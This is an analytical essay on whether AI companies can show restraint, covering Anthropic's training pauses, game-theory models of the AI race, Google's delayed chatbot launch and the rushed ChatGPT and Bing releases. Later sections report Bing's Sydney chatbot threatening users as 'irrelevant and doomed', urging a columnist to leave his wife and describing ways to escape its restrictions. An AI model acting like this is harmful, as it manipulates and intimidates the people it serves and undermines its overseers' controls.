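A narrow restriction is also easier to keep up, because the company gives up less. During its 14-day wait, for example, Anthropic can still use a new frontier model for safety and security work. But Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

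When a company commits in advance to a short wait, its customers, investors and staff know what they are waiting for. The 14-day rule is a good example. The six-week training delay is less definite, because Anthropic said it would extend it if security and safety work hadn't progressed enough by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next. The gap between that and 14 days gives a rough idea of how much longer he thinks Anthropic can wait when its rivals have to do the same.

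Restraint can also last because it benefits the company. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, told them to "go ahead". According to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves setting the pace and didn't need a law to slow down. He wrote that they faced huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already disliked models that behaved unpredictably, so trading some power for reliability was "simply good business".

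If Sacks is right, some restraint pays for itself. But customers reward only the kinds of caution they notice, and they may very much like using a model today that might help someone start a pandemic in two years. A court can make a company pay for damage after a disaster, but the damage could exceed the company's assets. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Sacks was also arguing against the companies' demands for regulation, so he had a reason to describe voluntary restraint as easy.

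### Whether the race is worth winning

People who argue for keeping up with rivals usually assume that AI development is an arms race, in which a company does better by racing whatever the others do. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, questioned this assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), using three versions of a simple game.

Two players each decide whether to build something, and building costs one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is ten units. In what Grace calls the suicide race, both players lose ten units if anyone builds. The version in between has a 50% chance of disaster if anyone builds, and if the players are lucky, the rules of the arms race apply. These are the average results for one of the players:

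| What happens | Arms race | 50% chance of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, so each player does better by building, whatever the rival does. When disaster is certain, each does better by holding back, whatever the rival does. With a 50% chance of disaster, the best choice is to do the same as the rival. If the rival holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building, so neither has a reason to break a joint slowdown. If the rival builds, a player gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back.

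Which of these games applies depends on the chance of disaster. With Grace's numbers, building alone stops being worthwhile when that chance passes 45%, and building alongside a rival when it passes 90%. Few people at AI companies would put the risk from their next model near 45%. But Grace made up the numbers, and she notes that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. If disaster meant a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of just over 8%. The 90% figure wouldn't change, because a rival that builds anyway exposes both players to the disaster. So a worse disaster makes a joint slowdown more attractive, but it doesn't strengthen the case for stopping alone when a rival will never stop.

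Stopping first can still be the better choice if the rival might follow. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50%, and one company decides first and its rival sees the decision. If the company builds, the rival builds too, and the company gets −6. If it stops, it gets 0 if the rival follows and −10 if the rival doesn't, so stopping is better if the rival is more than 40% likely to follow. Grace's own claim is more cautious. She doubts that simply holding back makes sense if a rival is mistakenly racing, but thinks that in theory it can be a good strategy when combined with talking to the rival.

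That depends on the rival judging the payoffs the same way. The eager rivals Karnofsky describes would still see an arms race. One objection to Grace's essay is that many policymakers and AI researchers expect much larger gains from AI than she allows for in her numbers.

The game also treats being overtaken as a loss of ten units, the same as being destroyed. That is surely too high for a company that mainly cares about the world's safety. If being overtaken were a loss of only two units, stopping would be no worse than building at a 50% risk, even if the rival never stopped.

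Karnofsky could object that the game gives a careful company no way to make AI safer by taking part. Grace's more elaborate model provides one. Players divide their effort between safety and speed, and some of one player's safety work also protects the other. In her example, AI that doesn't share human aims has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who works only on safety is certain to lose the race, but the rival gets half the benefit of that work. In the model, the player should still work only on safety, because it is better for the rival to win with some safety than for the player to win with none. Most people would probably expect racing to be the better choice.

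The result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work, and Grace says her models probably aren't very good. It also depends on the assumption that a company can do equally useful safety research without frontier models, which Anthropic denies.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that even if AI companies really are in a race, as some executives say, winning it may be a terrible idea. It compares the companies to cities that are each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

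Grace also argues that restraint is less unusual than people in AI tend to think. Human cloning might be valuable, for example, yet countries barely pursue it, and they didn't need a treaty to hold back. This is good evidence that a valuable technology can stay undeveloped for a long time, but weaker evidence about a company holding back alone, because laws and widely shared disapproval restrain everyone who might want to clone people.

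### A pause as a sign of danger

The people who build AI often say it is dangerous while continuing to build it. A company that stops gives up money and part of its lead, which it probably wouldn't do unless it believed its own warnings.

Williams and Freund make this argument about the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. They write that pausing would have been "a credible signal" that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to address the collective action problem. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Williams and Freund don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic reports that a model's risk is unacceptably high but justifies releasing it anyway.

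Even so, they came to accept the end of the commitment. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. As they saw it, the company had three options if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind, and they largely agree with Anthropic that falling behind is a real problem. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the promise, openly explain why, and publish more about its risks and plans.

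Their reasoning is about the promise to pause and doesn't affect the value of a pause itself. A company can pause without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it delayed training in November. A pause that no rule requires may be a clearer sign of danger, since the company can't be stopping merely to keep its word. But Amodei presented that delay as a precaution, so outsiders had little reason to take it as a sign of danger.

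A short, cheap pause is easy for a company to keep up, but it is also a weaker warning, because the company could make one without being very worried. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a piece of fiction from spring 2026, imagines an expensive pause, after which analysts expect Anthropic's value to fall by 50 to 70%. Nobody in the story can dismiss the pause as a gesture, though a bank analyst still asks, "Why did they do this really?"

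There is a little evidence that withholding a model gets governments' attention. After Anthropic held back Mythos, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute. But she may have been reacting to what the model could do, and might have said the same if Anthropic had released it.

### The argument for stopping first

In late 2026 people argued over a proposal called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposed it, while thezvi, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supported it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it obvious that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whether or not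 others do the same.

He thinks the 14-day wait achieves little. He calculates that if AI got out of control after six more generations of Claude, the waits would have given humanity at most 84 extra days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Häggström's principle is hard to reject if Anthropic would delay the disaster by stopping. The principle's opponents mostly doubt that it would, because a rival might reach the same point at about the same time. A company might still have a moral duty not to cause the disaster itself, but that is a separate argument, and fulfilling that duty wouldn't necessarily gain anyone extra time.

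A more modest proposal from 2026 was for Anthropic to stop work on more capable models for three months. The company would put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause and invite the other companies to join. The argument was that rivals probably couldn't catch up by much in three months, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure to follow.

The proposal's author also thought that losing the lead mattered less than Anthropic claims. If a capable enough AI can work out how to keep AI under control, a careless company can use it for that too, since no company wants to lose control of its own models. If the problem is extremely hard, nobody will solve it in time, and it doesn't matter who is ahead. This argument leaves out the possibility that a careful company could solve the problem but a careless one would get it wrong. Anthropic's case for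 staying at the frontier depends largely on that possibility.

### Whether anyone would follow

When Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June 2026, it wrote that a pause by one company was "achievable immediately" but would mainly "change who the front-runner is", according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Calls for AI Pause as Industry Races Ahead*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted in July that no company could realistically slow down alone.

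Lawfare points to the 2023 open letter that asked all AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow. This shows how hard it is to get a company to go first, but not what would have happened if one had.

Companies have sometimes followed each other in smaller matters. After Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, OpenAI made the same commitment. The Race to the Top worked quickly here, though thezvi says the companies haven't given evaluators everything they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Outside evaluators also cost far less than a long pause, so a rival's willingness to match a commitment to evaluators is little evidence that it would match a pause.

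A failed pause might also use up a company's best chance to raise the alarm. One opponent of the three-month proposal thought a company could pause in this way only once, and that doing so had very little chance of leading to a global pause. On that view, it is better to wait for stronger evidence of danger. But a company that waits may lose its lead in the meantime, and one that pauses briefly loses so little that it could probably try again.

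### If people take it for marketing

A pause can fail as a warning if people think the company is advertising. Tech Trenches takes this view of Anthropic's training delay. Before Anthropic listed its shares, its prospectus described the delay as a risk to the business. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented it as leadership on safety. Anthropic had also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the listing, so the delay affected a future training run but didn't keep those products from customers.

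A company can answer some of this suspicion by letting outsiders check its plans and by holding back a product it clearly wanted to sell. In October, Anthropic agreed to let the organisation METR independently evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN. Evaluators with enough access could in principle confirm when a training run was due to start and when it actually started.

The suspicion that a company's restraint is partly advertising matters more for some purposes than for others. If a pause is meant to convince governments that AI is dangerous, they have to believe the company is worried. A Race to the Top can work even if the suspicion is correct, because rivals that see caution winning customers and recruits have a selfish reason to copy it. But that gives them a reason to copy only the parts that customers and recruits can see.

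## Whether Google's caution before ChatGPT was about safety

Google had a capable chatbot by 2020 and kept it from the general public for about three years. It opened a chatbot called Bard to users in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google says it waited because the technology wasn't ready. The US government has argued in court that the company was protecting its search business.

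### Meena and LaMDA

The fullest account of the early years is a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018, and Google described it in a 2020 research paper. His team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had first done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, said the company's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet its AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had announced these principles in 2018, around the time employees protested against its work on a military drone project. Some staff also worried about a repeat of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

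Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, later joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives wouldn't allow a public demonstration. Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two men to stay but wouldn't promise to release LaMDA, according to people who spoke to the Journal anonymously. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which released its chatbots to the public the following year. Shazeer said in an interview that they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

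While withholding the chatbot, Google was also fighting with its own ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, said Google fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough. In May 2021 it promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and a week later Pichai played recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference.

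Fox Business reports, citing Blake Lemoine, that Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at a conference in May 2022. Lemoine, a Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, says Google dropped the plan when his conclusions began causing controversy inside the company. Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with the chatbot. In August 2022, Google let the public try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in a few structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

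### The code red and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, employees asked whether Google was losing its edge. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, replied that Google was moving more conservatively because it faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a small startup did, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*. According to Gizmodo's summary of the meeting, Dean and Pichai were concerned that a chatbot's mistakes could make people trust Google's other products less. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and safety.

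Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red". *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) compared this to pulling the fire alarm. Pichai brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back into planning. An internal memo seen by CNBC told the LaMDA team to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, and warned that some employees would stop attending unrelated meetings.

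Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot. *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) said that trusted testers would get Bard first and that the public would get it in the coming weeks. In one of Google's promotional examples, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. On 8 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. The error probably wasn't the only cause, since investors had also just seen Microsoft's new search engine, but it was the kind of embarrassment Dean had warned about.

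Google began opening Bard to the public on 21 March, and in *Try Bard and share your feedback* it called Bard "an early experiment". The same day, Pichai told employees that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023).

### What Bloomberg found

Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a republished Bloomberg investigation, gives a much worse picture of the launch. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents. Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar", another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and many of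 them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

The investigation also describes a change in how Google decided whether a product was ready. In December, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, called a meeting and suggested that faster releases might need some compromises. Google scored products in several categories before release. Gennai said engineers would still need a score of 100% for child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, meaning the reduction of bias. The article doesn't explain how Google calculated these scores, so it is hard to tell how much bias a score of 80 or 85% would have allowed. Workers told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

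In a risk evaluation submitted in March, members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. She replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that worked on it.

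In her reply, Gennai doesn't deny the most important part of the story, that her reviewers opposed the launch and more senior people went ahead. People still disagree about whether the guardrails and disclaimers adequately addressed the reviewers' objections. Some people at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Other claims depend more heavily on the anonymous workers, who said Google had told its ethics and safety staff not to get in the way of its new AI tools. Disappointed employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The Washington Post, which interviewed 11 current and former employees for *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023), found more mixed opinions. One employee described Google's list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard as "reasonably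 clear and relatively robust", while others thought the scoring was mostly for show. The Post also reported that Google had lowered its bar for launching experimental tools to smaller groups.

### Releasing the product and holding back the papers

Google became more secretive about its research as it released more products. In February 2023 Dean told his researchers that they could publish their work only after Google had turned it into products, according to two anonymous sources in the Washington Post. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The rules had already tightened for people working on large language models in December, after the code red. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes a later rule that makes researchers wait six months before publishing papers that Google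 considers strategic.

Dean gave a commercial reason for the change of policy, but the earlier policy is also evidence of why Google was cautious. Before ChatGPT, Google kept its chatbot from the public but published research that helped others build one, including the paper that introduced the transformer. This suggests that Google was worried more about what its own chatbot might say to users than about thewider spread of the technology. Such a worry can still be about safety, but it is narrower than the fears of catastrophe behind Anthropic's policies.

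### Whether Google had something to hold back

Both sides in the government's antitrust case against Google agree that the company delayed releasing AI technology it already had (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that the company had been "keeping it behind the covers" while gradually developing it.

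However, Google did not have a finished product. A Google spokesman told the Journal there was a big gap between an interesting prototype and something people could safely use every day. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), a talk at Stanford, Brin says Google "underinvested" after publishing the transformer paper and didn't take the work as seriously as it should have. Neglect may therefore explain some of what looked like caution.

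Still, Bard first launched on a lighter version of LaMDA, so Google didn't need to invent a new model after ChatGPT appeared. If Lemoine is right, Google had considered a release in May 2022. It had also been demonstrating search tools with LaMDA-style answers internally since early that year. It could have released something sooner, even if the result would have been poor.

### Accuracy, reputation or advertising

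The best evidence that Google was sincerely concerned about harm is an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, gave the Associated Press in November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). He said Google didn't want people to mass-produce AI content without any controls, and he didn't think it would be responsible "for us to be the people driving that". Since he said this before ChatGPT's release, Google can't have made up the explanation to excuse being late. But he was an executive speaking publicly, and any company would prefer to attribute a slow release to responsibility.

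Raghavan gave a similar explanation in October 2023, when he testified that releasing the technology had not seemed "quite yet responsible" because of concerns about factuality and toxicity. He was under oath, which makes it less likely that he made this up. But Google was on trial for illegally maintaining a monopoly, and the Justice Department was arguing that the company had held back AI to protect it. As Alba and Nylen point out, the department had its own reason to argue this, because it needed to show that Google had harmed consumers, and deliberately delaying new technology could count as harm.

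Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who left Google in 2022, rejected the safety explanation. "It's not that they were cautious," he told the Washington Post, adding that Google wasn't willing to undermine its existing revenue and business model. He had seen the company from the inside, but by then he was running a rival chatbot company. His explanation is plausible because Google makes most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly gives people less reason to look at them. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared public demonstrations could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising. However, none of these accounts quotes an executive or an internal document that gives advertising as the reason for refusing to release Meena or LaMDA.

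There is better evidence that Google was worried about its reputation. Dean talked about this concern to his own staff, whom he had less reason to impress than the public or a court. Brin said in 2025 that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He is more believable because he was admitting to an expensive mistake, though a founder would also find it easier to admit to fear of embarrassment than to protecting a monopoly.

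The refusals fit this motive well. A limited release of Meena to researchers would have put few members of the public at risk and taken no visible business from search, but it could have embarrassed Google if the researchers had published the chatbot's worst answers. Lemoine's story, if true, also fits. Google said his claims about sentience had no merit, so it had no safety reason to cancel a release over them, but it did have reason to fear bad publicity.

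Concerns about reputation and safety are often impossible to separate, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice harms the user and embarrasses the company. Google's AI principles don't settle which concern drove its caution, because they were the official reason for refusing to release Meena and still applied when Google released Bard. Google said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, which could explain why it released Bard. But Gennai's reviewers still thought Bard wasn't ready, so Google probably also became more willing to accept the risk.

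Google may also have waited because it expected to lose little by waiting. Pichai admitted in 2024 that the sudden public interest in AI had surprised him (Business Insider, 2024). That is compatible with sincere concern about safety, but it means nothing had really tested that concern before ChatGPT.

Google was cautious partly for safety, in the narrow sense of avoiding false, biased or offensive answers. The evidence that it also feared for its reputation is stronger than the evidence that it was protecting its advertising, though outsiders would find the advertising motive harder to detect.

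### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI clearly moved first. Google had thought about releasing LaMDA before, but there is no sign that it had set a date by the time ChatGPT came out. In the memo, Google told the LaMDA team that its new priority was "a result of ChatGPT". The memo is much better evidence than the order of the launches, because it is Google's explanation to its staff, written at the time and not meant for the public.

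ChatGPT's effect on the launch date is less certain. In October 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, that is roughly when Bard came out, which would mean OpenAI hardly changed the timing. That is hard to believe, given the code red and the reorganised teams. Pichai also has a reason to suggest that Google was close behind. He said in the same interview that the chatbot still had a lot of issues and would have been risky to release, so without a rival the delay could easily have been longer.

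The effect on Google's standards is clearer. Google told the Journal that it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products, and that because there was now so much excitement, it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. Excitement doesn't make a chatbot's advice on scuba diving any safer, but it does make people more forgiving of its mistakes, and Pichai said that when ChatGPT launched he knew "the window had shifted". Google therefore had less reason to wait if it had mainly been afraid of embarrassment, but it gave way to competition if it had mainly been afraid of harming people.

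A defender of Google could answer that once millions of people were using ChatGPT, another flawed chatbot would add less harm than the first would have, and a safer one might even reduce the harm by drawing users away. Ghahramani had objected to Google driving the change, and by March 2023 OpenAI was driving it. But this argument doesn't account for the people who would trust Bard because it came from Google. Dean had told staff in December that Google's reputation was a reason to be more careful than a startup.

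Former employees also told the Washington Post that some researchers had left for startups because they were frustrated that Google wouldn't put chatbots into search. Amodei claims the opposite, that caution attracts recruits, though Google's caution probably appealed less to people worried about AI after its dispute with Gebru.

Alphabet had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022 and could have survived for years without a public chatbot. But most of that money came from search advertising, so a rival that threatened search put the whole business at risk. In February 2023, about six weeks after Google declared its code red, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit still thought the danger was small because ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate and outdated, and too expensive to produce, O'Brien reported.

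## How far rivals set the launch dates of ChatGPT and Bing chat

ChatGPT pushed Google into releasing a chatbot, but OpenAI had also hurried to launch ChatGPT, reportedly because of rumours about an unreleased Anthropic chatbot. Ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot against OpenAI's advice, and users soon began posting its hostile and bizarre messages. The evidence that one company's haste caused another's is much better in some of these cases than in others.

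### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

In 2022 some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately working on a chat interface. According to a June 2026 Reuters report republished by Inside Retail, officials at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside OpenAI's next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the new plan as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

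Reuters relied on four anonymous people who spoke more than three years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to list their shares first. That rivalry may have coloured their memories. But the New York Times had reported something similar in early 2023. Summarising that story in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly "to avoid being upstaged by other companies". The two reports may share sources, but the explanation long predates the contest over share listings.

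However, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had given Microsoft a few weeks' notice of its plan to test a chatbot in public. If that notice was much longer than two weeks, OpenAI already intended to release something before Altman heard the rumours, and the rumours only sped up the release.

Mollman (2023) reports in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* that OpenAI and Microsoft both said they shared the technology with the public partly to learn from users' feedback. OpenAI used the feedback in December to change the guidelines for the people who review its models' answers. Altman also warned that month that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" and that nobody should rely on it for anything important.

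OpenAI called ChatGPT's release a "low-key research preview", and its staff don't seem to have expected much from it. An account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the number passed a million within five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch.

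The two explanations could both be true. OpenAI may have wanted to release a chatbot to get feedback, and then released it in November instead of March because it feared Anthropic. If so, the rumours brought ChatGPT's release forward by about three and a half months, or less if the March plan was never firm.

However, nothing in the Reuters report suggests that OpenAI had chosen March out of caution. It may have planned to launch the assistant together with GPT-4 simply because that was good marketing. So OpenAI hurried ChatGPT's launch because of a rival, but there is little evidence that it gave up any restraint.

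Anthropic, the rival in question, had trained Claude months earlier but was keeping it for research, so OpenAI was trying to beat a product that Anthropic had so far chosen not to release. Competitors can't be expected to slow down because of restraint they don't know about or don't expect to last.

### What users in India had already seen

Microsoft began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), Sydney's messages became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting this, the chatbot's reply included "You are alone and powerless" and "You are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't confirm that the messages were authentic,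 but they closely resemble ones that American users received three months later.

Semafor reported that another user on the forum thought Microsoft should remove the bot or "fix it completely". The customer service representative answering the complaints didn't seem to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether the problem involved Bing.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote after the American launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. He later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some cases. His first statement suggests that the complaints never reached the people deciding when to launch. That is less serious than reading the complaints and launching anyway, but it is still a bad failing for a company that was testing the chatbot to find its faults.

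### The launch and the limits that followed

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited set of users on 7 February 2023, and Altman appeared at the event. Microsoft (2023) described it as a search engine that could summarise results, hold a conversation, and write poems, jokes and letters. A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking to the chatbot, which produced messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. Roose admitted he had been trying to push the system beyond its usual responses, but he was still "deeply unsettled". Other users reported that the chatbot argued with them and described ways to escape its restrictions.

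Within two weeks of launching Bing chat, Microsoft had limited users to five messages per chat and 50 per day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Jordi Ribas, who ran Microsoft's search and AI work, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce "a tone that we did not intend". The chatbot also started declining questions about its feelings or Sydney.

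Microsoft showed restraint by imposing the limits after the launch, while Google was preparing to open Bard. It gave up little by doing so, because most people looking something up don't need a two-hour conversation. Microsoft could have imposed the limits from the first day if someone had acted on the complaints from India.

### OpenAI's warning

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft early that year to move more slowly. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't Ready*, OpenAI warned about "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology without training it more" and was particularly worried that the Bing chatbot would give inaccurate or bizarre answers.

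Many outlets repeated this story, including TheWrap in *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*, but they all relied on the Journal, so their reports don't make it more certain. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and by June people at OpenAI had good reason to distance themselves from Bing's early behaviour. OpenAI might also have had a commercial reason to want Microsoft to wait, because the two companies' sales teams sometimes pursued the same customers.

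Still, the story agrees with Microsoft's earlier confirmation, made when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, that Bing had been running an early version for five weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Microsoft had therefore released the model to the public before OpenAI was ready to release it under its own name.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the launch in an interview with Wired published at about the same time as the Journal's report. He said Microsoft hadn't launched the chatbot the first day he saw it with GPT-4, because it had to "build a safety harness". But he said the company also knew that it "couldn't do all the alignment in the lab". (Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as its makers intend.) "You have to align it in the world," he said. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology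 officer, had told Roose in February that problems like the ones Roose encountered "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

Nadella is right that a company can't foresee everything people will type into a chatbot. That is a reason to release one to a small number of users and watch what happens, which is roughly what Microsoft did. But it's a poor defence of this failure, because Microsoft had already tested the chatbot outside the lab, in India, and a user had reported the same kind of behaviour in November.

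It is also unclear whether Microsoft needed to hurry. OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks after the Bing launch, so Microsoft might have had to wait roughly that long for a better-trained model. Google opened Bard to the public a week after GPT-4's release. Microsoft couldn't have known Google's date, and Google might have moved faster or slower if Microsoft had waited, but a five-week delay wouldn't obviously have let Google launch first.

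The ethics consultant Reid Blackman argued at the time that it was hopeless to expect companies to make a "great financial sacrifice" that no law required. That is a good argument for regulation, but waiting a few weeks would hardly have been a great sacrifice for a company as large as Microsoft.

### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes in 2021 for deciding when a model was ready. Microsoft says the two companies defined levels of capability that would trigger a review by their joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's first release, or before either company used it in a product.

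In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had bypassed this board in 2022 by testing GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the users' knowledge. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Altman doesn't seem to have told OpenAI's directors about it. A New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16* describes an employee taking one director aside after a meeting to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the missing review was "kind of completely ignored".

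Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave a similar account in May 2026 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Courthouse News, she said test versions of ChatGPT had been released in India through the Microsoft partnership without initial safety or board approval. She took this as a sign that OpenAI wasn't upholding its own safety processes, although the New Yorker puts more of the blame on Microsoft.

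Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the company had used GPT-4 in India, but Microsoft later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam. Companies rarely make such admissions unless they are true, so the use of GPT-4 is well established. The claim that Microsoft skipped a required review depends more on the New Yorker's interviews and documents and on Campbell's testimony. When reporters first asked about Sydney in February 2023, Microsoft had said only that it began testing "earlier models" in India in late 2020.

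The test matters because OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on the board as a check, rather than one company making a promise on its own. Microsoft reportedly bypassed the board within about a year, and OpenAI was in a weak position to object because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

### How much ChatGPT hurried Microsoft

The Journal reported that Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing when it learned that ChatGPT was coming. Some of its executives had misgivings about the timing, and employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing. Ars Technica, in the article quoted by Slashdot, cites these concerns as part of the reason Microsoft rushed.

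That may be true, but people can resent a partner for launching first without changing their own schedule. Some people at Microsoft saw an advantage in going second, because they could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. No Microsoft memo has come to light like the one in which Google told its staff that ChatGPT was the reason for their new priority. And if Microsoft skipped the safety board's review in India before ChatGPT appeared, it was already inclined to move fast. Had OpenAI waited until March, Microsoft might have launched in February anyway, and the public would have first met this kind of chatbot through Bing.

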